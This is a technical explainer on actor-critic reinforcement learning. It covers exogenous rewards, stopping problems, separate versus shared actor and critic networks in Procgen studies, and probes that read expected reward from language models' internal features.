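Although exogenous reward cancels on average, it still adds noise to individual returns. Dietterich and colleagues tested the effect of this noise by running Q-learning on a simulated phone network built from five days of hourly data on 105 cells. Q-learning converged in 165 steps when they removed the estimated exogenous reward. By then, Q-learning on the full reward had made 73 percent of the same improvement, and it needed another 90 steps for the rest.

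Q-learning might be expected to gain more than an actor from removing exogenous reward, because it has to store the level of reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (Trimponias and Dietterich, 2023) extended the earlier work with a causal definition of exogenous variables and experiments on PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. Removing exogenous reward also sped up learning with PPO, even though that reward contributes nothing to an actor's average update.

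A good baseline removes some of the noise but usually not all of it. The state value accounts for what is predictable from the current state, such as the usual evening peak, but not for a traffic accident an hour later that fills the network with calls. Subtracting the exogenous rewards also removes such surprises. This leaves the average update unchanged because, given the current state, the surprises are independent of the action. Venkatraman and colleagues' condition for using extra information in a baseline relies on the same kind of independence.

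Removing exogenous reward can also make matters worse. Dietterich and colleagues show that it lowers the variance of returns only if

Var(exogenous return) > −2 Cov(exogenous return, endogenous return)

They built a task that violates this condition: the left side is 0.235 and the right side is 0.388. The two kinds of reward tended to move in opposite directions, so each canceled some of the other's noise. Q-learning was slower with the exogenous reward removed than with the full reward, as the theory predicts. Their two algorithms that automatically find exogenous variables did better than this and matched learning on the full reward, because they also found exogenous variation that the designers had not noticed.

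An actor may need an exogenous variable as an input even when it does not need the exogenous reward. If one frequency setting works better when demand is heavy and another when it is light, the actor needs to observe demand, although its actions cannot affect it. Demand then appears in r_end(e,x,a) as well as in r_exo(x).

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks in which the exogenous variables affect neither the reward nor the variables that the agent controls, like birds overhead while someone walks a forest trail. Its algorithm learns a near-optimal policy that ignores the exogenous variables, and the number of episodes it needs grows only with the logarithm of the total number of variables. With 100 two-valued variables, of which the agent controls three, there are about 10³⁰ states but only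 8 combinations that matter. The algorithm looks for a set of controllable variables that is large enough for the agent to act well. It does not have to identify every irrelevant variable, which can take an impractical amount of data when an action's effect on a variable is tiny.

When exogenous variables can affect the choice of action, a learner cannot ignore them so easily. In *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026) give a bound on regret, the reward a learner loses while learning. The bound's main terms grow with the number of exogenous states, not the number of states the agent controls. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence.

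### When the actor must know what continuing is worth

An actor still depends on values, because the advantage of an action includes the value of the state it leads to. Long-run consequences therefore affect what the actor learns. In the original warehouse, the actor only needs to represent that walking to the storeroom is worth more than the letter, and it would behave the same whether the walk were worth 5 or 500.

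The situation changes if the alternative varies. Suppose the letter in the hall has a visible price tag x that differs in every episode. For a robot that always takes the crate, walking is worth 9, so it should take the letter if x is above 9 and walk if x is below 9. An actor that chooses correctly for every x must contain the number 9 in some form, and an observer could find it by varying the price until the robot switches.

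This is a *stopping problem*, in which one action takes a visible offer and the other continues. In most such problems, the value of continuing also varies. Suppose the robot sells a crate to one of several buyers. Each offers a price drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, and the robot must accept or refuse it before seeing the next. The robot must accept the last offer if it reaches it, and later rewards are not discounted.

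| Buyers still to come | Value of refusing the current offer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Refusal not allowed |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 6.95 |
| 4 | 7.42 |

With one buyer to come, refusing is worth the average offer, 5. With two to come, the next offer is above 5 half the time, and those offers average 7.5. The other half of the time, the robot refuses again and expects 5 from the last buyer, so refusing is worth 6.25 on average. Each later entry is calculated from the one before it in the same way.

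The robot should accept any offer above the value in the table. It should accept an offer of 6 with one buyer to come but not with two, so the actor cannot treat these situations alike. Whenever continuing has different values in two situations, the best actions differ at a price between those values. If every price can occur, the actor must therefore distinguish all the values that a critic would have to distinguish just before an offer arrives. This means the actor needs the number of remaining buyers, although it did not need the number of remaining parts on the assembly line.

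Baseline invariance still holds in this task. If the robot received a 1,000-point bonus for completing a sale, every expected return would rise by 1,000, because every episode ends in a sale, but the thresholds would stay at 5, 6.25 and so on. The actor has to represent the value of continuing relative to accepting, on a scale set by the current offer, but it still cannot recover the total return.

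How precisely the actor must represent the value depends on which offers occur. If buyers only offer 2 or 9, the robot should always accept 9 and refuse 2 unless this is the last buyer. It then needs only one bit, indicating whether this is the last buyer, instead of the whole column of thresholds.

### Is a policy simpler than a value function?

These examples differ on whether policies or state values are harder to compute, and simple constructions show that neither is always harder. With k actions, however, computing the best policy never takes more than k − 1 comparisons beyond computing its action values, because the best action is the one with the largest value.

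For state values, consider three one-step tasks, each involving a function f that can be arbitrarily hard to compute.

| Rewards | Value under the best policy | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 pays f(s), action 2 pays f(s) − 1 | f(s) | Always take action 1 |
| An action pays 1 if it equals f(s), otherwise 0 | 1 | Take the action f(s) |
| Stopping pays a visible x, continuing pays f(y) | The larger of x and f(y) | Stop if x is above f(y) |

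In the first task, the policy is trivial and the value can be arbitrarily hard. This is exogenous reward in its purest form.

In the second task, by contrast, the actor has to compute more than the critic. The task resembles a set of mathematics problems that all have a correct answer, with a verifier that gives a reward of 1 for finding it. A perfect solver has an expected reward of 1 on every problem, so its critic could output a constant, while the actor still has to solve the problems. An imperfect solver's expected reward is its chance of getting each problem right, which may be hard to predict, so the critic's task is this easy only at the very end of training.

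In the third task, the stopping problem, the policy and the value are about equally hard to compute. Someone who could only query the policy could recover the value, f(y), by binary search. Each query halves the range of possible prices, so ten runs of a network that computes the policy locate f(y) to within a thousandth of the range. The policy therefore cannot be much easier to compute than the value.

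These constructions show that each case is possible, but not how often it arises. A task with a fixed goal and no trade-offs is likely to resemble the first or second. A task in which the agent must weigh visible, varying rewards against an uncertain future will contain something like the third.

### What the actor needs while it is still learning

All the minimal representations above are for finished policies. Jong and Stone proposed ignoring a feature if the states it separates share the same best action, and their test explicitly requires a policy that has already been learned. A policy in training may need features that the final policy can drop, because the advantages it learns from depend on its current behavior.

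Suppose the crate in the storeroom is always worth 10, but the box is worth 5 on Mondays and nothing on Tuesdays. The letter is worth 4, and a sign in the hall shows the day. The final policy can ignore the sign because it takes the crate on both days, which makes walking worth 9.

Early in training, the robot might take the crate only 20 percent of the time. Walking is then worth 0.9 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5) = 5.4 on Mondays and 0.9 × (0.2 × 10) = 1.8 on Tuesdays. The better choice in the hall is to walk on Mondays and take the letter on Tuesdays, so the sign matters. Without the sign, walking is worth 3.6 on average, so the robot learns to prefer the letter, visits the storeroom less often and has fewer chances to learn about the crate. But once the robot takes the crate about 26 percent of the time, walking is the better choice even on average. The outcome therefore depends on whether the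 robot learns to take the crate faster than it learns to prefer the letter.

Some features also stay useful after training if a bonus for randomness keeps the policy sensitive to the size of each advantage. An actor trained with this bonus still treats the rooms worth 10/5 and 2/1 differently, although taking the crate is best in both.

### Features that an actor does not need

An actor can also contain features that serve no purpose at any stage. The definition that Garcin and colleagues use requires the fewest internal states, but the policy gradient does not. Two actors that give the same probabilities in every state earn the same expected return, even if one computes more than the other.

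The softmax formula shows what happens to a surplus feature. Let hⱼ be a feature in the last layer before the logits, and let wₖⱼ be the weight that connects it to the logit of action k. The average gradient on the feature in state s is

Σₖ π(k|s) A(s,k) wₖⱼ

If the feature has the same weight w for every action, this equals w times the average advantage, which is zero. Such a feature shifts all the logits equally, so it doesn't change the probabilities. The average update doesn't push the network to develop or remove it.

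The weights wₖⱼ can still change, because each has its own gradient. If the crate tends to have a larger advantage in states where the feature is high, training will strengthen the feature's connection to the crate's logit. A feature that tracks the value of a state can therefore become useful by correlation, even if a perfect policy for the task would not need it.

Surplus information can enter the actor in at least two ways. First, the actor's first layers start with random weights, which usually mix the input rather than delete parts of it. If the observation shows the whole assembly line, the number of remaining parts can probably be recovered from the features before any training. Second, useful features can also carry surplus information. A network that has to locate the part under inspection may also locate the end of the line, and the distance between them is close to the information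 required by the critic.

Engineers can discourage a network from keeping information that its policy does not need. *Weight decay*, which shrinks all weights a little at each update, gradually weakens connections that training does not maintain, and a narrow layer leaves less room for extra information. Neither is part of the policy gradient, and neither specifically targets information about value. A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity from a network's features. If a probe finds the number of remaining parts in an inspector's actor, this alone does not show that the actor uses the number to make decisions.

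## What do separately trained actors and critics represent?

Experiments can test whether trained actors discard information about value. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, started from two levels of Ninja, a video game where the agent must reach a goal to its right. The opening views are equivalent apart from the background, and the best move is the same in both. But a standard agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. The only reward is 10 points at the goal, so with their discount factor of 0.999, the two openings are worth about 9.76 and 9.51 to an agent that always reaches it.

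The opening view doesn't show how long the level is. A critic can therefore predict the values of both levels correctly only by recognizing each one, for instance by learning that a black background means a higher value than a blue one. Raileanu and Fergus argued that when the actor and critic share a network, the actor also learns to rely on such shortcuts and then plays badly on unfamiliar levels.

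They found signs of this in agents trained with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, using one network as both actor and critic. In the game Ninja, the value predictions of an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly over an episode, as the true value does, although a single frame does not show how many steps remain. The predictions of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not show this trend, and that agent played new levels better.

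### Predicting advantages instead of values

Raileanu and Fergus proposed the DAAC (decoupled advantage actor-critic) algorithm, which gives the actor and the critic separate networks. The actor's network also predicts the advantage of the action taken, and the errors of this prediction help train the network's features. Like the actor's average update, this extra training signal leaves out the level of return.

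A variant called IDAAC is also designed to remove information about the time remaining from the actor's features. A small additional network takes the features from two moments of an episode and predicts which came first. The actor's network is trained to produce features from which that order can't be predicted.

They tested both algorithms on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games with procedurally generated levels. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels from the full range. The table gives average scores as percentages of PPO's. It includes Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), which deliberately trains the actor's features to predict value.

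| Algorithm | Training levels | Full range of levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did best on the training levels but worse than DAAC on the full range, as one would expect if value information encourages memorization. However, DAAC's lead on the full range comes from only two games, BigFish and Plunder. Over the other 14 games, DAAC and PPG both average about 130 when each game's published score is divided by PPO's, though this method gives slightly different averages from those in the table. The gap between IDAAC and DAAC is also much smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 6 points. The best weight for IDAAC's extra objective on Procgen was the smallest that Raileanu and Fergus tried, so hiding the remaining time from the actor seems to have added little.

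Ablations of DAAC bear more directly on what the actor needs. Replacing the actor's advantage output with a value output, while keeping the separate critic, lowered scores on new levels. Adding an advantage output to an ordinary shared network did not match DAAC either. Both results suggest that value prediction harms the actor's features, at least when it trains them on the same small batches as the policy.

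The third piece of evidence is weaker. Raileanu and Fergus trained shared PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that the agents with higher value loss generalized better. But the number of levels could explain both. With 25 million training steps, an agent gets 125,000 steps per level when there are 200 levels and 2,500 when there are 10,000. Fewer steps per level make the values harder to fit and the policy less likely to overfit, so the correlation would appear even if value prediction did the actor no harm.

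### Does an actor need the critic's gradients?

By contrast, the earlier paper *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary PPO with a version that used separate networks for the actor and critic, and concluded that sharing a network was critical in Procgen. Raileanu and Fergus reported that the version with separate networks made no progress on many of the games. They suggested that the policy gradient is too sparse and noisy to train a network to extract visual features, whereas value errors provide a denser signal.

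PPG is a compromise between separate and shared networks. It trains separate actor and critic networks for 32 rounds, then runs an auxiliary phase in which a value output attached to the actor's network learns to predict the returns from all those rounds. A penalty keeps the action probabilities close to what they were before the phase. The value output is used only to improve the actor's features.

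Garcin and colleagues, who gave the earlier assembly-line example, later found that using separate networks for the actor and critic improves PPO on both training levels and new ones, without adding an output to the actor. The separate networks also outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters.

The number of passes each network makes through a batch of data may explain the conflict. In the PPG experiments, one pass was nearly always enough for the policy, while the value function benefited from several. Cobbe and colleagues concluded that PPO needs extra passes only because its value function is otherwise undertrained. Raileanu and Fergus searched over schedules and chose one pass for the actor and nine for the critic, and Garcin and colleagues used the same schedule for their separate networks. The separate networks in the 2020 comparison may have failed because their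 critic was poor, not because their actor lacked features. However, none of these studies ran both schedules on separate networks, and the PPG experiments also trained for longer, at 100 million steps.

The schedule also complicates Garcin and colleagues' comparison. Their shared PPO agent made three passes for both objectives, while the agent with separate networks made nine for the critic and one for the actor. Any difference between the two agents could therefore be due to the schedule as well as the architecture.

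The studies also seem to disagree about advantage prediction, but their results are compatible. Garcin and colleagues added an advantage output to their separate PPO, with the same weight as in DAAC, and saw no noticeable difference in performance. Raileanu and Fergus found that an advantage output is better than a value output, but they never tested separate networks without any extra output, relying on the 2020 comparison to rule that option out. An advantage output could therefore be better than a value output and still be no better than none. If so, the actor needs accurate advantage estimates from the critic, and DAAC worked mainly because it provided them without training the actor on value.

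Evidence from a different kind of algorithm also suggests that the critic's gradients can do harm. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) tested off-policy agents built on transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Training was stable when the actor and critic had separate transformers, but performance collapsed when they shared one. Freezing the shared transformer during the critic's updates brought performance to about the level of separate ones, so the collapse came from the critic's influence on the shared features rather than from sharing itself.

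### Four measures of information

Performance is only indirect evidence of what a network represents. Garcin and colleagues used a more direct measure, *mutual information*, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information between an actor's features and the level the agent is in is zero if the features reveal nothing about the level, and log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, if they always identify the level from among 200 equally common ones.

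The researchers trained agents on Procgen with PPO, PPG and DCPG, a close relative of PPG. After training, they recorded the agents' play on the training levels and sampled 4,096 time steps. For each step they noted the network's features, the level, the action, the features at the next step, and the discounted return the agent collected from then on. The estimator compares each point with its three nearest neighbors. Roughly, if steps with similar features also have similar returns, the features carry information about value.

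The table shows how each separate PPO network differed from the shared one.

| Information in the features about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return from this step on | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive steps | +23% | −48% |
| The features at the next step | −96% | +324% |

Three of the rows fit the theory well. The actor kept less information about the level and more about actions, and the critic did the opposite. In the last row, the actor's features at one step came to carry almost no information about its features at the next. An ideal inspector on the assembly line would show the same pattern, since the verdict on one part does not predict the verdict on the next. A critic's features should be linked over time, because the value of a state includes the discounted value of the next state.

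PPG and DCPG showed the same kind of specialization. Garcin and colleagues also studied four simulated robot-control tasks with distracting video backgrounds, but they list no settings for a shared PPO network on those tasks. The comparison between shared and separate networks is therefore based only on Procgen.

### Why the separate actor held more value information

In the return row, the separately trained actor held 37 percent more information about value than a network trained partly to predict value, nearly as large an increase as the critic's. This contradicts the simplest version of the theory, under which one would expect the actor to hold less because it gets no gradient from value errors.

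Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The critic might influence which states the agent visits, so that the screens themselves contain more information about value. Alternatively, information learned by the critic might reach the actor through the advantage estimates, making the actor better at extracting information about value from a given screen.

To distinguish these explanations, they divided the information in the features by the information in the raw observations, a ratio they call *compression efficiency*. For information about value, the ratio was 89.3 percent in the shared network and 90.1 percent in the separate actor, with standard errors of 2 and 4 points. The separate actor therefore extracted about the same share as the shared network, and nearly all of the 37 percent increase must have come from the observations. This favors the first explanation for PPO. The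 test cannot determine which explanation is right for PPG and DCPG, which train the actor's features on value directly.

For level identity, the same ratio fell from 65.2 to 52.3 percent, a relative drop of 20 percent, which accounts for the whole decrease in the table. This result is sensible because the agent does not choose which level it plays, so the change should come from the network and not from the data.

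The separate critic's ratio for value was 93.7 percent, so an actor that never trained on value kept almost as large a share of the available value information as a network trained only on value. Playing well may require most of that information. A wide network may also keep most of what it receives whatever it is trained to do, as the earlier discussion of random first layers suggests. The ratio for an untrained network would help to separate these possibilities, but Garcin and colleagues do not report one.

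A more skillful agent gets more predictable returns, which could also increase the value information in the observations, regardless of the critic's preferences. Suppose a screen shows that the goal is either near or far, with equal probability. A reliable agent earns 10 points if it is near and 9 if it is far, so the screen carries 1 bit about the return. If the agent instead fails half the time at random and then earns nothing, the screen carries only 0.5 bits. Separation improved PPO's scores, so better play could explain some of the increase in value information.

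But skill cannot be the whole explanation. Garcin and colleagues also gave the critic an additional objective, MICo, which arranges features so that the distance between two states reflects the difference in their values. This increased the value information in the observations in most cases, but generally lowered performance. When they instead trained the critic to predict the environment's dynamics, the observations usually contained more information about the actions taken. In both cases, changing only what the critic learned changed the data the actor collected.

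### How a critic can affect the data

Garcin and colleagues attribute this influence to the critic's role as a baseline. But a pure baseline cannot change the direction of the actor's update on average, so the influence must come from sampling noise or from some other use of the critic's predictions.

PPO usually estimates advantages by *generalized advantage estimation*, which also uses the critic's predictions to partly replace distant rewards. A reward k steps ahead keeps a fraction λᵏ of its usual weight, where λ is an adjustable setting, and predictions for the intervening states supply the rest. Garcin and colleagues used λ = 0.95, so for the opening move of a 50-step Ninja level, the reward at the goal would keep only about 8 percent of its weight.

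An error in the critic's prediction for the current state still cancels on average, but an error for a later state does not, as in the example of the two merged storerooms. If the critic overestimates the value of some kind of state, the actor learns to reach such states. The critic's features and training objective help determine which states it misestimates, so the effect could plausibly arise this way, although Garcin and colleagues did not test this separately.

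Sampling noise can matter even when the critic serves only as a baseline. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy that trains on several environments at once with a critic that cannot distinguish them. In one example, three arms give rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 in an easy environment and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in a hard one, and the two environments are equally common. If the actor chooses each arm with equal probability, the average reward is 0.8 in the easy environment and 0.2 in the hard one, so the critic predicts 0.5 for both.

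| Arm | Weight in easy environment, shared baseline | Weight in hard environment, shared baseline | Weight in either, separate baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Second | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Worst | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

For each arm, the two shared-baseline weights average to the weight in the last column, so the expected update is the same. But with the shared baseline, each time the actor tries the worst arm in the easy environment, it becomes more likely to choose that arm again, and each time it tries the best arm in the hard environment, it becomes less likely to choose that arm again. The actor's path can differ greatly between the two baselines, but Liu and colleagues prove that the ordinary policy gradient eventually finds the best arm with either one.

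Their remedy is to give the identity of the agent's environment to the critic but not to the actor. On Procgen levels that the agents had not trained on, two versions of this change raised average scores by 21.2 and 40.8 percent. For a simulated two-legged walker on unfamiliar terrain, they raised the average return from 90.7 to 155.6 and 190.4. The added information thus made the critic more useful to an actor that did not have it, which agrees with the differences between actors and critics that Garcin and colleagues measured. The larger experiments use learned critics, so better predictions may also have helped in ways that the three-armed example leaves out.

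The actor can also influence the critic. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) found that agents with smaller actors collected poorer data and that their critics underestimated action values. The paper suggests that these pessimistic critics lead to too little exploration.

### When value training helps the actor

If value information encourages memorization, PPG should not work as well as it does. It trains the actor's features on value four times as often as shared PPO did in Garcin and colleagues' experiments, and it performs much better.

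The likely reason is the data used for that training. In Garcin and colleagues' experiments, PPO learned from batches of 16,384 steps, while PPG's auxiliary phase pooled 32 of these, or 524,288 steps. When they varied the size of the pool, performance and the actor's value information rose only with large, varied batches. Information about the level rose mainly because of the additional updates. Training a network to predict returns across many situations at once favors features that work everywhere, such as the distance to a visible goal.

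*PPG Reloaded* (2023) reached a similar conclusion from experiments on all 16 games. Cobbe and colleagues had emphasized the extra value training and the long gaps between auxiliary phases, but the later study obtained the same performance without either, as long as the data stayed varied and the penalty on policy changes was strong enough. *DNA* (2022) also transfers value information to a separate actor under a constraint on the policy, but it uses only the current batch.

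A shared network can also work under these conditions. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Moon, Lee and Song, 2022) introduced DCPG, which trains value less often than the policy but on more data. Between value updates, DCPG keeps the value predictions close to their old outputs. The researchers had noticed that when an agent trains on more levels, a value update that helps in one state is less likely to help in others. They took this as a sign that the critic was memorizing individual states. Delaying its updates reduced the problem and improved scores on both training and new levels.

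Level information in the actor is not always harmful. PPG's separate actor extracted 75.5 percent of the available level information, compared with 52.3 percent for PPO's. Garcin and colleagues' upper bound allows for this.

The actor can also benefit from learning about things other than value. Training its features to predict the environment's dynamics tended to improve PPG and DCPG, even though it generally reduced the value information in those features. Altering the images during training to make the data more varied helped all three algorithms. Garcin and colleagues suggest that actors benefit from learning almost anything that holds across levels, and that whether it concerns value or dynamics matters less.

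### What mutual information can and cannot show

Unlike many probes, mutual information can detect any statistical relationship, not only those a simple model can read. But like a probe, it does not show whether the network uses the information. In Ninja, an agent next to a bomb may have a lower expected return and may also need to jump. A feature that detects bombs carries information about both, even if the actor uses it only to decide when to jump. The 37 percent increase is therefore no evidence that the actor computes a value estimate.

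The estimates also depend on the geometry of the features. In theory, shrinking one feature a thousandfold leaves its mutual information unchanged, because the scaling is reversible. But a nearest-neighbor estimator can miss the shrunken feature, because it hardly affects the distances between points. Garcin and colleagues found their results broadly stable when they changed the number of neighbors or the distance measure, but a higher estimate could still mean that the same information became more prominent in the features.

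Information is even harder to estimate for raw images, because each Procgen frame contains 12,288 numbers and there were only 4,096 samples. The estimates were sometimes higher for the features than for the images from which the network had computed them. This is impossible for the true values, so Garcin and colleagues capped the ratio at 100 percent. Underestimating the information in the images makes compression efficiency look too high. If the size of this error differs between shared and separate agents, it could hide a real change in how much information the actor extracts.

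Later work has applied these ideas more often than it has tested them. For example, *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) adopted DAAC because of the argument that shared features overfit. None of the 2025 and 2026 follow-ups described here repeats the mutual-information measurements, so the detailed findings on specialization still come from one research group.

A more direct test would feed the same recorded frames to a shared network, a separate actor and an untrained network. All three would receive the same information, so any difference would have to come from the networks. Training separate networks with three passes each, as well as with one and nine, would show how much of that difference is due to the schedule.

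## Can expected reward be read from a policy that was never trained to predict it?

Even when the actor and critic were separate networks, the critic in Garcin and colleagues' game agents influenced which data the actor saw. Language models trained with a group-mean baseline have no critic, so they are a cleaner test of what a policy represents about reward. The state value of a prompt is then its success rate, the share of the model's answers that the verifier accepts. Subtracting the group mean removes this number from the update, yet a simple probe can often predict the success rate well from the model's internal features. It is less clear how the information got there and whether the model uses it.

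### A linear probe in place of a critic

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, introduced POISE, a training algorithm that takes its baseline from a probe on the language model's own features. The probe's input comes from a prompt and one response to it:

- the features at one layer, averaged over the last ten tokens of the prompt
- the same features, averaged over the last ten tokens of the reasoning
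- three averages of *token entropy*, the model's uncertainty about each next token, over the whole response, the reasoning and the final answer

For Qwen3-4B, the probe's prediction is a weighted sum of 5,123 input numbers. The probe is trained to predict the average reward of other responses to the same prompt, so it learns how often the model succeeds on that prompt, not whether this particular response is correct. Fitting the probe does not change the language model's weights, so no value loss shapes the features.

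Choi and colleagues tested the probe on four models with 1.5 to 120 billion parameters and five datasets covering mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following. They compared it with a critic that started as a copy of the language model. They trained both on the same 4,096 examples per dataset and compared their predictions with the success rate over eight responses to each held-out prompt. The probe had the higher correlation in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and the smaller average error in 16. The table gives the correlations for two of the models.

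| Dataset | Qwen3-4B, critic | Qwen3-4B, probe | GPT-OSS-120B, critic | GPT-OSS-120B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Math (mathematics) | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| AceCoder (coding) | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| ToolDial (tool use) | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| IF-RLVR (instructions) | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

The best of these correlations are close to the highest achievable. Eight pass/fail marks are a noisy measure of a success rate, so if success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a perfect prediction would have a correlation of only about 0.89. The critic's correlation of 0.06 on coding looks more like a failure to train a very large network on 4,096 examples than a sign that coding prompts contain no information about difficulty.

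### What the response gives away

The comparison favors the probe because the critic received only the prompt, while the probe also received a complete attempt at it. Choi and colleagues measured what each input contributes for Qwen3-4B on math problems.

| Probe input | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 0.49 | 0.251 |
| Prompt features | 0.57 | 0.234 |
| Token entropy | 0.78 | 0.152 |
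| Reasoning features | 0.82 | 0.132 |
| Prompt features, reasoning features and entropy | 0.83 | 0.124 |

When the probe is given only the prompt, its correlation on DAPO-Math is 0.57, below the critic's 0.68, although its average error is slightly smaller. Most of the probe's advantage must therefore come from the response.

A model's attempt at a prompt can show how hard the prompt is, even if the model doesn't represent its chance of success anywhere. Token entropy is computed from the action probabilities, which every policy has. If a model is more certain of its tokens on problems it can solve, its success rate can be estimated from its output probabilities. Entropy alone gives a correlation of 0.78.

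The choice of layer also matters little. With entropy included, a probe on layer 1 reaches 0.81, and the best probe tested, on layer 19, reaches 0.83. A network has done little computation by the end of layer 1, so the features there mostly reflect which words are present. The wording at the end of the reasoning may therefore be enough to tell a smooth solution from a failed one.

### The prediction as a baseline

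A probe that reads a response cannot supply the baseline for that same response without biasing the gradient. Suppose the model solves a problem half the time, and the probe predicts 0.8 after a correct response and 0.2 after a wrong one. The responses then get weights of +0.2 and −0.2 instead of +0.5 and −0.5, which shrinks the gradient by 60 percent. The bias can also favor a style. If hesitant wording lowers the prediction, it raises the response's weight, so training makes the model's wording more hesitant.

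POISE avoids this by sampling two responses to each prompt and using the probe's estimate from each as the baseline for the other. The baseline proof then applies, as it does for the leave-one-out baseline. The program also computes the baselines before refitting the probe on the current batch, so they don't depend on the current rewards. Venkatraman and colleagues applied the same principle to an ordinary critic on a program-reasoning task. They gave the critic the other three responses to the prompt, with their rewards, and the policy learned better than with a plain critic or a group mean.

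In a controlled test, Qwen3-4B averaged 25.8 percent on seven competition mathematics benchmarks before training and 50.1 percent after training with POISE. The average after training was 40.7 percent when the probe read the response it was scoring, 47.5 percent when the probe read only the prompt, and 49.3 percent when PPO with a separate critic was used instead.

The main experiment mixed six domains, including mathematics, code, science and logic. The table shows average scores over 17 benchmarks.

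| Source of the baseline | Responses per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| Reward of the other response | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| Group mean (DAPO, a variant of GRPO) | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| Separate critic (PPO) | 1 | 57.2 | 49.3 |
| Probe (POISE) | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

Choi and colleagues attribute part of POISE's gain over DAPO to a wider variety of prompts in each batch. When the number of responses per batch is fixed, sampling two responses per prompt instead of eight allows four times as many prompts. They prove that spreading responses over more prompts never increases the variance of the gradient. POISE leads the other methods by only 0.6 to 2 points.

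These results show that the probe predicts success well enough to reduce noise, but not that the policy relies on the same information. The probe's error changed little while Qwen3-4B's average reward rose from about 0.45 to 0.65, but the program kept refitting the probe, so the features that carried the information could have changed.

### Difficulty before the answer, correctness after it

POISE builds on two kinds of probe. The first predicts, before the model writes anything, whether it will succeed. *The LLM Already Knows* (Zhu et al., 2025) estimates difficulty from hidden states in this way, and *No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado et al.) predicts correctness with a linear probe on the question alone.

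Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, compared several such predictors on four models and two benchmarks. They measured the probability that a predictor ranks a question the model solves above one it fails, where guessing gives 0.5. Their own probe averaged 0.67, and their reimplementation of Cencerrado and colleagues' probe averaged 0.60. Asking the model to rate its own confidence gave 0.52. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for one of the models it beat every probe on both benchmarks. Much of what these probes detect may be surface features of the question, such as its length, so the evidence that a model represents its chances of success before answering is fairly weak.

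The second kind of probe predicts correctness after the model has produced an answer, and it performs better. When Xu and colleagues moved their probe to the last token of the response, the same measure mostly stayed above 0.8. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that a probe on hidden states can also predict whether an intermediate answer is correct, with well-calibrated probabilities. The models often kept checking answers that were already right. Stopping them when the probe assigned a high probability of correctness saved many tokens, so the models had not fully used the information the probe detected.

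### Removing what a probe finds

Information is *decodable* if a probe can recover it from a network's features, and *used* if the network's behavior depends on it. To test for use, researchers have to change the features and see whether the behavior changes.

The clearest case comes from *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025), in which Lee, Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. The model writes successive attempts and marks each as working or not. A linear probe on the features just before the verdict distinguished correct attempts from wrong ones with more than 90 percent accuracy at most layers. Adding the probe's direction to the features could also reverse the verdict.

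Next, Lee and colleagues switched off parts of the network on 300 problems that the model had solved. They first removed the later-layer output vectors that best matched the probe's direction for a correct attempt. The model became less certain but usually still accepted its correct answer. They then tested attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. When they instead disabled three of the 576 heads, which compared the attempt with the target number, the model almost always rejected its correct answer and kept searching. These three heads were therefore more important to the verdict than the vectors that best matched the probe.

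This model uses information about whether its attempt is correct, but an actor needs that information here to choose between stopping and trying again. The result therefore doesn't show that a policy keeps value information that its actions don't require. The training run also included a critic, apparently as a separate network.

Xu and colleagues looked for something closer to the state value. They trained a small network to predict the eventual reward from one layer's features, and they call the 1 percent of features to which the network was most sensitive *value neurons*. They then set those features to zero in a 7-billion-parameter model and measured its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems.

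| Features set to zero in one layer | Accuracy, average over four layers |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Random 1% | 74.6% |
| Top 1% for predicting the next token | 76.4% |
| Top 1% by size of weights | 71.6% |
| Top 1% by Wanda, a standard measure of importance | 65.8% |
| Top 1% for predicting reward | 20.3% |

When the researchers zeroed the value neurons in one layer, accuracy fell to 1.2 percent. Doing the same in another layer lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 40 points but changed scores on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points. The researchers took this as preliminary evidence that the features are specific to reward.

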